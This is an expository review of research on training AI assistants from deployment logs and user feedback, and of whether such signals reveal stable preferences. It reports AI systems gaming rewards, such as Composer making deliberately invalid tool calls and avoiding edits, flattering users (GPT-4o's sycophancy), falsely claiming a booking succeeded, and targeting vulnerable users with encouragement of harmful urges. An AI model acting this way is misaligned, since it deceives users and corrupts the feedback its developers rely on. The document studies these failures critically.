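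The other way uses what the complaint says. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer with the complaint available, and the smaller models learned to produce that answer from the original request. For comparison, the researchers also trained them on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the request alone. These are the results with WildChat data:

| Model and benchmark | Trained on answers from the request alone | Trained on answers that used the complaint |
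|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 shorter questions, but worsened them on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already explain what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

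Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback is useful and that the usual evaluations miss its benefits. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the answers, with and without the complaint. They didn't train either model. Another model then checked whether each revision resolved the complaint:

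| Model | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% |
| Small (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked at cases where the revision that used the complaint resolved it and the other revision did not. An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, should have preferred the first revision every time, but it did so in only 34 percent of the large model's cases and 54 percent of the small model's. In the rest, it preferred the other revision or called a tie. A further analysis suggested that the judge gave too much weight to changes of style.

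The figures from real conversations are uncertain because people often disagreed with the automated check of whether a revision had resolved the complaint. On 63 cases, their agreement with the check was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check also had access to the complaint, so it favored answers written to satisfy it, even if they were worse in other ways. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been reasonable choices.

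The evidence is better for errors that the researchers planted themselves. They altered good answers, for example by removing the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so that the command deleted every user. Human agreement with the check was 0.81 for these errors. A message that explained the fix raised the small model's success rate from 43 to 78 percent and the large model's from 86 to 96 percent. Even a message that said only that something was wrong helped a little.

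Before the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes. Gemini 3 Flash judged that 47.9 percent of complaints should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of a sample of these decisions. In their example of a complaint that shouldn't, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, though the next person who asks may want meat.

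This could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Liu and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of complaint, so their models could have learned to make pasta vegan without being asked. Biased judging might also have lowered the models' WildBench scores, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the same judge, GPT-4, usually gave higher MT-Bench scores to the models that had learned from complaints.

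Feedback can also mislead when users don't know whether the assistant succeeded. For example, a customer who wants a refund may sincerely thank an assistant that falsely claims to have issued one. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on the day's attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. On one benchmark, the simulated customers couldn't check whether the assistant had completed their task. Although the system interpreted their reactions correctly, 80 percent of the attempts the model learned from on that benchmark were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

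### Choosing when to interrupt a programmer

Accepted edits avoid the problem of interpreting messages, but someone still has to decide how much an acceptance is worth. Take the simple version of Cursor Tab's reward from earlier, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

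0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. To maximize its reward, the model should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The model tries out suggestions on users without being given these probabilities, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that earn more reward.

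The developers picked the 25 percent threshold for this example and then chose rewards to match. For any threshold t, they could set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The same log could therefore train a model to interrupt whenever the chance of acceptance is above 10 percent, or only when it is above 50 percent.

A threshold of 25 percent implies that a rejected suggestion does a third as much harm as an accepted one does good. The company can't check this ratio in the log, because a rejection doesn't show how distracting the suggestion was. Some programmers would probably put up with many bad suggestions to get one good one, while others would rather have none. Jackson and colleagues say the real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion, but the company must still decide what each outcome is worth.

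The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher, so users must have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they used to accept 30 out of every 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. That is probably a real improvement, but the model could have achieved it by learning when to show nothing, without learning anything new about what code people want.

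### Retraining every five hours

Cursor's developers use a similar approach for Composer, a model that edits code on request. They collect billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, convert users' reactions into rewards and update the model. If the new version passes their tests, they release it and start again. The cycle takes about five hours, which lets them train mostly on reactions to the latest version.

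Jackson and colleagues report these results for Composer 1.5 from A/B testing, in which different users get different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The post gives no margins of error for these fairly small changes. The faster responses might explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. The first two measures track the sort of user reactions that the training is meant to improve, so they aren't independent evidence that users were better off, especially since Composer sometimes learned to exploit its reward.

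Most feedback reaches Composer within an hour of an edit. A reward calculated that soon can't reflect whether a programmer still likes the code when they have to change it a month later.

Cursor doesn't seem to have kept the five-hour retraining cycle for every version. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026) describes Composer 2 as a fixed model and calls its five-hour retraining a myth.

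### Predicting preferences from mouse and eye movements

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, participants asked chatbots about topics they had probably heard of but didn't know well. The researchers used the mouse and gaze records to calculate features such as how long people spent on each answer and how far into it they read. They trained their prediction model on 695 comparisons.

The 64 percent accuracy mentioned earlier, up from 55 percent with text alone, is probably a little too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the model. Accuracy was 61 percent when the model used every feature.

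Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, especially for long answers, partly because people had to move the mouse over an answer to scroll through it. The researchers assumed that people spend more time on answers they like, which was generally true in their data. Outside an experiment, a programmer may also spend a long time on an answer because it is confusing.

The researchers then used different sources of preference labels to train eight small language models with forms of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the resulting answers from 1 to 10:

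| Source of preference labels | Accuracy in predicting votes | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual votes | Not applicable | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Predictions without mouse data | 61% | 0.11 |
| Predictions without gaze data | 63% | 0.35 |
| Predictions from all selected features | 64% | 0.19 |

Predictions of the participants' votes produced a larger gain than the votes themselves, even though more than a third of the predictions were wrong. Chang and colleagues think this is because the predictions came with confidence levels, which let the researchers give more weight to clear cases. That may be right, but it also means a higher score doesn't show that the assistant learned these participants' preferences more accurately.

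### Learned preferences or corrected errors?

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide feedback into "fixes" and "specs". A fix is something every valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as a factual correction. A spec only favors some valid answers over others, as when a user asks for an analogy from the kitchen. They train one part of their system on fixes, which then apply by default, and another part to decide when a spec is appropriate.

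The component that handles specs receives only the task and a draft answer, so it can learn that people often want analogies in a certain kind of explanation, but not that a particular user always does.

A model can score much better on benchmarks by learning only to correct mistakes. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, simulated users only pointed out where a solution to a math problem seemed to go wrong. Training on this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, although the simulated users had expressed no personal taste. Another benchmark, IFEval, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, which nearly everyone wants. Users are more likely to differ on qualities such as communication style, which Cursor says existing benchmarks don't capture well.

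Some feedback mixes corrections with changes in style. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on math problems with two kinds of feedback. A step-by-step correction of the model's work mainly lowered the probability of the tokens where it went wrong. A reference solution lowered the probability of tokens throughout, even when the model's work was correct, because the solution reached the answer by a different route. Training with the corrections led to better results, 35.8 percent against 30.6 percent, though on a test of only 30 problems. If a user replies to a draft by pasting in their own version, self-distillation could similarly treat every difference in wording as a mistake.

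Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence here that follow-up messages reveal individual preferences. When the models had a persona, training on rewrites that used feedback gave a win rate of 62.5 percent for personalization, compared with 54.6 percent for rewrites that didn't. Fixing errors that anyone would want corrected can't easily explain this gap, because the judge was asked specifically about fit with the user. But the judge inferred each user's tastes from old conversations, and nobody asked the users.

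None of these studies ran a more direct test, in which users would return after a month and choose blindly between answers from a model trained on their own messages and answers from one trained on someone else's. Both answers would have to be correct, so that users could choose only by taste. If users reliably chose the model trained on their own messages, it would have learned a preference that lasted at least a month.

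## When training changes the behavior that is logged

When a developer trains an assistant on a log and releases the new version, users see different answers. The next log records their reactions to answers that the previous log helped to select. Suppose most programmers in January's log keep short drafts, so the developer trains the assistant to write shorter ones. By March it rarely writes a long draft. March's log will show programmers keeping short drafts almost every time, including programmers who would have preferred a long one.

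Training can also change which users appear in the log. Suppose 50 of 100 users like flattery, and training makes the assistant more flattering. If half of the other 50 leave, then 50 of the remaining 75 like flattery. The share of users who like it has risen from 50 to 67 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

Old answers also affect new ones directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so the model gained nothing by using emojis. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on.

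Developers still have good reason to train on recent logs. When Nie and colleagues trained on conversations with the latest version of the model instead of earlier versions, a measure of engagement among active users rose by 10.6 percent.

Training on logs of user behavior can go wrong in at least three ways. The model may exploit the way the reward is calculated, win users' approval without helping them, or change what they want.

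### Exploiting the reward

Cursor's Composer learned two exploits while its developers, Jackson and colleagues, were retraining it on users' reactions. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests Composer makes to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward that a failed attempt could earn. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

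Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were presumably useful, but nothing in the reward pushed Composer back towards editing, and its rate of edits began to fall steeply. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

An exploit like this can raise the share of edits that users keep while leaving them with fewer useful edits. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and keep 90 percent of the easy edits and 40 percent of the risky ones. They keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the assistant instead responds to every risky request with a question, they keep 72 of 80 edits. The share they keep rises from 80 to 90 percent, but they have eight fewer useful edits.

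Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark, and that each exploit becomes a bug report. Their two examples are weak evidence for this, because they mention no user complaints about either exploit. Complaints about the broken tool calls might not have affected training, because the developers were discarding the examples that contained those calls.

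Meta's experience offers better evidence, though it is mixed. For version 12 of the character model, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, an unusually high figure. But engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent in a live test, so real users' behavior did expose the problem. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

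By contrast, users' behavior made the exploit look like a success in the experiment by Han and colleagues, who trained one version of Meta's assistant with a large weight on predicted Love reactions. The rate of Love reactions rose by 28 percent in a live test. But the share of answers containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Its score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16 percent.

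The model had learned that people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would raise Love reactions by only about 2 percent, so most of the increase probably came from something else, such as the assistant's more cheerful tone. Users may have liked that tone. But the researchers had to read the answers to find the extra goodbyes, because the Love rate didn't show them.

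Real users are therefore most useful for catching an exploit when the developer measures something that the reward doesn't include. Engagement was such a measure for version 12, but love reactions couldn't be one for a model trained to get them.

### Winning approval without helping

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

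Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, it had decided from early use and feedback that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

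Real users helped expose this failure, which is consistent with Cursor's argument. But they had also helped cause it, and the trial before release relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were used in training.

OpenAI thinks the cause may have been the ratings combined with the update's other changes, which affected how the model used memory and newer data. Research on whether preference training causes sycophancy is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. Researchers often count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, but a model may do so because it gives more weight to the user's opinion or because it was already less sure of its answer. The paper finds that later training mainly affects how firmly models hold their answers.

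Nie and colleagues found a more specific reason to distrust thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying good night, and to skip them when it asked a clarifying question. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions, the opposite of Composer's mistake. The researchers used these predictions only to help select training examples, not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

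Other forms of approval have their own side effects. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies by Meta's BlenderBot chatbot, along with users' responses. They trained classifiers to predict different reactions, had the chatbot write 20 possible replies, and picked the one with the best predicted reaction. Human judges then compared these replies with the original chatbot's:

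| Reaction the reply was picked for | Wins minus losses | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| User writes a joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies likely to draw a long response from the user produced the largest gain in human preference. It also led to more unfriendly replies, perhaps because people write at length when someone annoys them. Choosing replies likely to draw a joyful response halved the rate of controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues note that this could also discourage conversations about serious subjects, such as injustice or a bad day.

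Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) found similar side effects with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, they trained a model on real logs to predict 39 user behaviors, then used it to pick replies for simulated users. Picking replies that users would agree with raised their predicted chance of returning by about 1 percentage point. Users also expressed less distress, but they wrote about three fewer words per message, and the researchers think they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Picking replies that drew longer messages instead led to more distress and rumination.

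A combination of 26 signals avoided these problems in the simulations, and a model trained on it improved retention in a live test. That is encouraging, but users may return to a mental-health chatbot without getting better. The researchers use retention partly because symptom surveys are hard to run at this scale.

The most worrying results come from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

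In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Only 2 percent of them would reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This targeting would be hard to detect. Even if the chatbot encouraged all of these users, a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13 percent chance of including none of them. The chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

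The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced the lies with a subtler problem. The assistant started to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

We can't infer from this how often real assistants manipulate people, because the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and used language models to play the users. But the targeting result requires only a small group of users who give bad feedback and some way for the model to recognize them.

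### Changing what users want

OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people enjoy flattery at first but later find it annoying. But a system trained for long-term satisfaction can also succeed by making users easier to satisfy.

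*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function, R_θ, can change. Here θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the assistant's actions can change it. In the potato-chip model of impulsive and reflective selves, by contrast, temptation overrides a person's wishes without changing them.

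Suppose a beginner asks an assistant for help with code in five sessions. Each time, the assistant can explain the code or hand over a finished program. At first, the beginner wants to learn, and values a finished program at −1 and an explanation at 0. But after receiving one finished program, they lose interest in learning and value each further one at +1. Should the assistant satisfy the beginner's original preferences or the changed ones?

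| Whose values count | Formula | Five finished programs | Five explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beginner at the start | Sum of R_θ0 | −5 | 0 |
| The beginner at the time of each session | Sum of R_θt | −1 + 4 = 3 | 0 |
| The beginner at the end | Sum of R_θH | +5 | 0 |

If we score each session by the beginner's values at that time, the system scores higher by changing those values whenever there are more than two sessions. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on engagement over time is similar, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Using only the final values is even riskier, because it ignores the person's original objections. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard training on human ratings, where people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

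Counting only the original values protects this beginner, but when someone starts out with harmful beliefs, it rewards the assistant for preserving those beliefs. It can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant trained to satisfy that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

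The researchers consider five other rules:

- The assistant could look only at the current session. It would then explain the code to our beginner, but it might also offer clickbait, which pleases people now and costs their trust later.
- It could use the values the person would have had without the assistant. This gives up on helping people to develop better values than they would have reached on their own, and a developer can't observe those values directly.
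- It could satisfy people's current values without changing how those values would have developed. A tutor that followed this rule couldn't make a bored student interested.
- The developer could choose one set of values as the right one, but would have to justify that choice.
- The assistant could act only when every version of the person would be at least as well off as with no assistant. This is the safest rule, but often the only thing it permits is doing nothing.

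We can't tell which rule is best from the scores alone. Suppose the person in our example is a busy manager who feels obliged to learn programming, then realizes after finishing one program that they never needed to. The scores could be the same, but most of us would probably find this change harmless or even good.

Retraining on newer data doesn't necessarily help. Once the beginner has lost interest in learning, they will tell the developer that they want finished programs, and the new reward model will score finished programs highly. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

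Real logs contain some evidence of a related effect. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the range of concepts in WildChat conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions. The paper treats this as partial support for the idea that people and models reinforce each other's beliefs. But a new release may also attract different users or tasks, and people can discuss fewer concepts without their preferences changing.

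### Comparing choices across versions

A consistency test is much harder to interpret when the log covers several versions of an assistant. Suppose a user picks explained answers over short ones with version 1, then does the reverse with version 2. Their taste may have changed, with or without the assistant's influence, or the developer may have trained version 2 to write better short answers. Treating each version's answers as separate options removes the false contradiction, but, as with separate tasks, choices made with one version can't then be checked against choices made with another.

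Data from Nie and colleagues show how easy it is to mistake new answers for new preferences. Their trained annotators compared answers in batches over several months. This is how often two reward models predicted the annotators' choices in existing conversations:

| Reward model's training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
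| Up to December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The December model also predicts September's choices well, so one reward model can fit both the old choices and the new ones. The September model's poor results on later batches, shown in the first row, are therefore probably due to unfamiliar conversations and answers rather than a change in the annotators' preferences within a month. This isn't conclusive, since a large model might distinguish the batches by their style and score them differently. The annotators also followed nearly constant guidelines, which ordinary users don't have.

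An analyst could adapt the method that Chen and colleagues used for seasonal tastes and check whether users' choices conflict more between versions of the assistant than between random halves of the log. More conflict between versions would show that something had changed. To tell whether the assistant had caused the change, the analyst would also need data from similar users who kept the old version over the same period. Companies make such comparisons in A/B tests, but Meta's tests of its character models lasted only seven days, which is probably too short to detect a gradual change in what people want.

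A pass is no easier to interpret. If version 2 rarely offers explanations, the beginner has few chances to choose one. If version 1 has already ended their interest in learning, they may choose finished programs every time from then on, which would make their later choices look stable.

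## Consistency penalties and better-designed logs

When logs reveal little about stable preferences, developers can build consistency into the model, hoping that people's preferences are more consistent than their behavior, or they can collect better data.

### Training a model on consistent shoppers

In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) tried the first approach with Chronos-2, a general forecasting model from Amazon. The model had been trained on many kinds of time series, but probably few that showed how someone on a fixed budget responds to prices. They therefore simulated 50,000 shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, a program drew random prices and randomly split a budget of 100 among the goods. It kept the purchase if the shopper's history still satisfied GARP, and otherwise tried another split.

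In a version with two goods and a budget of 10, suppose a shopper first buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), and the prices then change to (2, 1). The program would reject (4, 2), because it produces the violation from the Monday and Tuesday example, but it would accept (2, 6). By Afriat's theorem, each history that passes fits some utility function, so the researchers didn't have to pick a formula for utility.

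They then tuned Chronos-2 on 40,000 of these histories using LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters. To test the result, they used an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget 50 times among three investments. Only 20 of these people satisfied GARP. The model received each person's first 35 choices, along with past and future prices, and forecast what came next:

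| Choices forecast | Error before tuning | Error after tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

(The error is the average distance between the forecast and the actual bundle. Random purchases had an error of about 30.)

Training on perfectly consistent shoppers therefore improved forecasts for a group of mostly inconsistent people. But with ten choices to forecast, the tuned model did worse than the original for 33 of the 154 people. Forecasts tended to be better for people with a higher CCEI, but the correlation was only 0.456, too low for the CCEI to reliably predict whose forecasts would improve.

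It is also unclear how much of the gain came from consistency. The invented shoppers always spent exactly 100, so the model may have improved partly by learning that purchases must add up to the budget. To check, the researchers could have tuned another copy on shoppers who spent exactly 100 but chose at random, without the GARP filter. They compared the tuned model only with the original and with random purchases.

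### Penalties that need no labels

Andrews proposes testing the AI model's own answers instead. *Revealed Rationality* relies on representation theorems, such as Afriat's, which show that choices obey certain rules exactly when some well-defined goal could explain them. A developer could ask a model a batch of invented questions, measure how badly its answers break the rules, and penalize it during training, without anyone having to label the right answers. Andrews describes three such penalties.

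The simplest consistency penalty applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that some code will pass its tests and a 60 percent chance that it will fail. Those probabilities imply that 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket worth $1 if the code passes, and also for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. Someone who bought both at that price would spend $1.20 and always get back $1. The penalty is the guaranteed loss of $0.20 divided by the tickets' combined face value of $2, or 0.1.

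Another penalty, which applies to budgets, is 1 minus the CCEI, or 0.2 for the Monday and Tuesday purchases. Exact ties in cost can leave the CCEI at 1 even when purchases violate GARP, but Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the developer draws prices at random from a continuous range.

The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on tickets that each pay 1. Rain tickets cost 2 and dry-weather tickets cost 1, and the model buys four rain tickets and two dry ones. For someone who doesn't enjoy risk, buying more of the expensive ticket makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. With 100 to spend and the prices reversed, the model buys 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones, which makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. The choices satisfy GARP, because the model couldn't have afforded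 the second bundle the first time, but no single belief about the weather explains both choices. The penalty here is 0.5.

Andrews doesn't report training a model with these penalties. Aguiar and Kashaev worry that a GARP penalty could disrupt training in unexpected ways, and they cite evidence that the CCEI is very sensitive to how researchers measure it. They see their invented shoppers as a way to avoid both problems.

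### Does consistency recover what people want?

A consistency penalty can help if people's contradictions are mistakes. If they aren't, it may hide the problem. For the three users whose combined votes on A, B and C formed a cycle, a model that always ranks the options A, B, C would incur no penalty, although two of the three users prefer C to A. The other five rankings would also incur no penalty. A model that always writes short drafts would be consistent too, even for a programmer who wants long ones when studying. The contradictions in these logs were evidence that the data combined different people or tasks, and a consistent model no longer shows them.

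Andrews's first caveat is that coherence "is not enough", because a coherent model's probabilities and utilities "could be arbitrary". The penalties are meant to supplement other training signals.

An older experiment shows that consistent recommendations don't necessarily fit a customer's preferences. In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a customer's past choices between two investments, only one of which would pay out, and asked for recommendations the customer would like. With 25 past choices to learn from, GPT-4's recommendations had an average CCEI of 0.970, well above the human average.

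To see whether the recommendations also suited the customers, the researchers simulated 100 customers with known tastes. When given more past choices, GPT-4 got better at recommending safer options to cautious customers. But it barely learned how much extra weight customers gave to the worse outcome, and it did no better on this with 175 past choices than with one.

GPT-4 also copied mistakes. Suppose each point invested earns $0.50 in A or $0.90 in B, and A and B are equally likely to pay out. Putting everything in A is a mistake, since B offers the same chance of a larger payment. When the researchers supplied the choices of a real person who had made this type of mistake, GPT-4 recommended choices with the same flaw. Newer models may learn tastes better, but they still couldn't identify the mistakes from a record of choices alone.

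Even an assistant whose recommendations look right may have the wrong preferences. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an assistant that has a fixed ranking but may misread the list of options. Suppose a programmer asks which date library to use, and the assistant always mistakes library C for library A. It recommends A whenever A or C is on the list, and B only when B is alone. These recommendations show that it ranks A above B, but it could rank C anywhere. If a developer fixed the misreading, the assistant might start recommending C, even if C was the programmer's least favorite.

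Kops and Tsakas work out what would prevent this. If adding options to a menu changes the recommendation from B to A, the assistant must prefer A to B. As long as such comparisons never form a cycle, a ranking and a pattern of misreading can explain the recommendations, but more than one ranking may fit. The ranking can be identified only if any misreading amounts to consistently swapping the options' names. Recommendations that satisfy WARP on every menu rule out even this kind of misreading.

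Ten libraries make 1,023 possible menus. A developer could feasibly test software on all of them, but not people. These tests would also show the developer only the assistant's ranking. To find out whether it matches the programmer's, the developer needs better evidence about the programmer.

### A small experiment inside a product

The developer of a coding assistant could collect that evidence from volunteers. Suppose 100 programmers agree to take part. For four of each person's requests, the assistant writes three drafts that pass the same tests but differ in length or amount of explanation. The programmer compares the drafts two at a time, in random order, and can answer "no preference", making 12 comparisons in total across the four requests.

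Later that day, the product shows the programmer four of the 12 pairs again, without their earlier choices. A week later, it shows four others. It then shows four single drafts, some that the programmer chose and some that they rejected, and asks whether they would want more like each one. Here is what each part tests and costs, if a comparison takes a minute:

| Part of the experiment | What it tests | Time per person | Privacy cost |
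|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded menus | Consistency | 12 minutes | The developer stores rejected drafts as well as chosen ones |
| Random order | Context-independence | None | Very little |
| Repeated pairs | Persistence | 8 minutes | The developer keeps requests for a week and links them to one person |
| Recorded task | Context-independence | 1 minute | The developer learns what the person is working on |
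| Later question | Reflective endorsement | 2 minutes | The developer learns what the person regrets |

About 68 percent of people who chose at random would produce at least one cycle across the four sets of three drafts, but so would 31 percent of people who have a clear ranking and follow it in nine choices out of ten. The developer should therefore compare the number of cycles across the whole group with the number expected by chance, and avoid labeling individuals as inconsistent.

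As in the two-interval study suggested earlier, a difference in agreement between the same-day and weekly repeats would be evidence of change over time. With 400 repeats at each interval, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person contributes several answers. A sample of this size could detect a fall in agreement from 80 to 68 percent across the group, but not measure how well any one person's preferences persist.

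The product should also swap the drafts' positions in a random half of the repeats. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a similar design to study how alike people thought two answers were. When annotators saw the same pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Judgements of similarity may be steadier than preferences, though. If every repeat reverses the order, researchers also can't separate the effect of order from the effect of time.

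That study also included pairs of identical answers to check that annotators were paying attention, and the annotators gave these pairs the highest similarity score in 31 of 32 cases. The developer could also include a pair of identical drafts, since a strong preference between them would suggest that someone wasn't reading them.

It would also help to ask how strong each preference is, because a developer might otherwise mistake near-indifference for a change of taste. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could call an answer "slightly better" or "much better". The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent when repeated that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

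Recording the task shows whether the same people choose short drafts for debugging and long ones for learning. Four requests are too few to establish this for one person, but a pattern might appear across the group.

By the time of a weekly repeat, the programmer has probably finished the job, so the second choice is partly hypothetical. They may also have found a bug in the draft. Rejecting a draft because of a bug isn't a change of taste, so the product should ask whether they found one. People may also answer the later question the way they think they should.

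The largest privacy risk comes from keeping the code, which may belong to the programmer's employer. The developer could delete it after the last comparison and keep only the choices, positions, tasks and features of the drafts. The developer should also get specific consent for an experiment that takes 23 minutes and asks people about their regrets. In Zhu and colleagues' study of the Ash mental-health chatbot, users opted in to research on their data, but the company relied on its terms of service to assign them to different versions. People who volunteer for the experiment might differ from other users, so the developer should check whether the two groups use the product in similar ways.

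### Inferring value from return visits

Return visits are much cheaper to record. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use them to extend Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves. They assume that a tempting visit makes people likely to return soon, but that the effect fades quickly, while the effect of a useful visit lasts longer. In their model, the rate at which someone visits is

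μ + the sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the person's usual rate and s is the time since each past visit. The average number of extra visits that a visit directly causes is α₁ through temptation and α₂ through usefulness, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which these effects fade. The researchers' simulations mostly used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If we measure time in days, two different visits would raise the daily rate by these amounts:

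| Visit | Immediately | After one day | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tempting (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mostly useful (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Each visit directly causes half an extra visit on average, so the number of returns can't distinguish them, but the timing can.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds, the content varies enough, and what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. The last condition is doubtful for an assistant, because a programmer who returns after ten minutes is often still working on the same bug. The method also needs a lot of data, and one simulation used about a million visits by a single user. The researchers haven't tested the model on real users, and it leaves out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning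 regardless of their experience.

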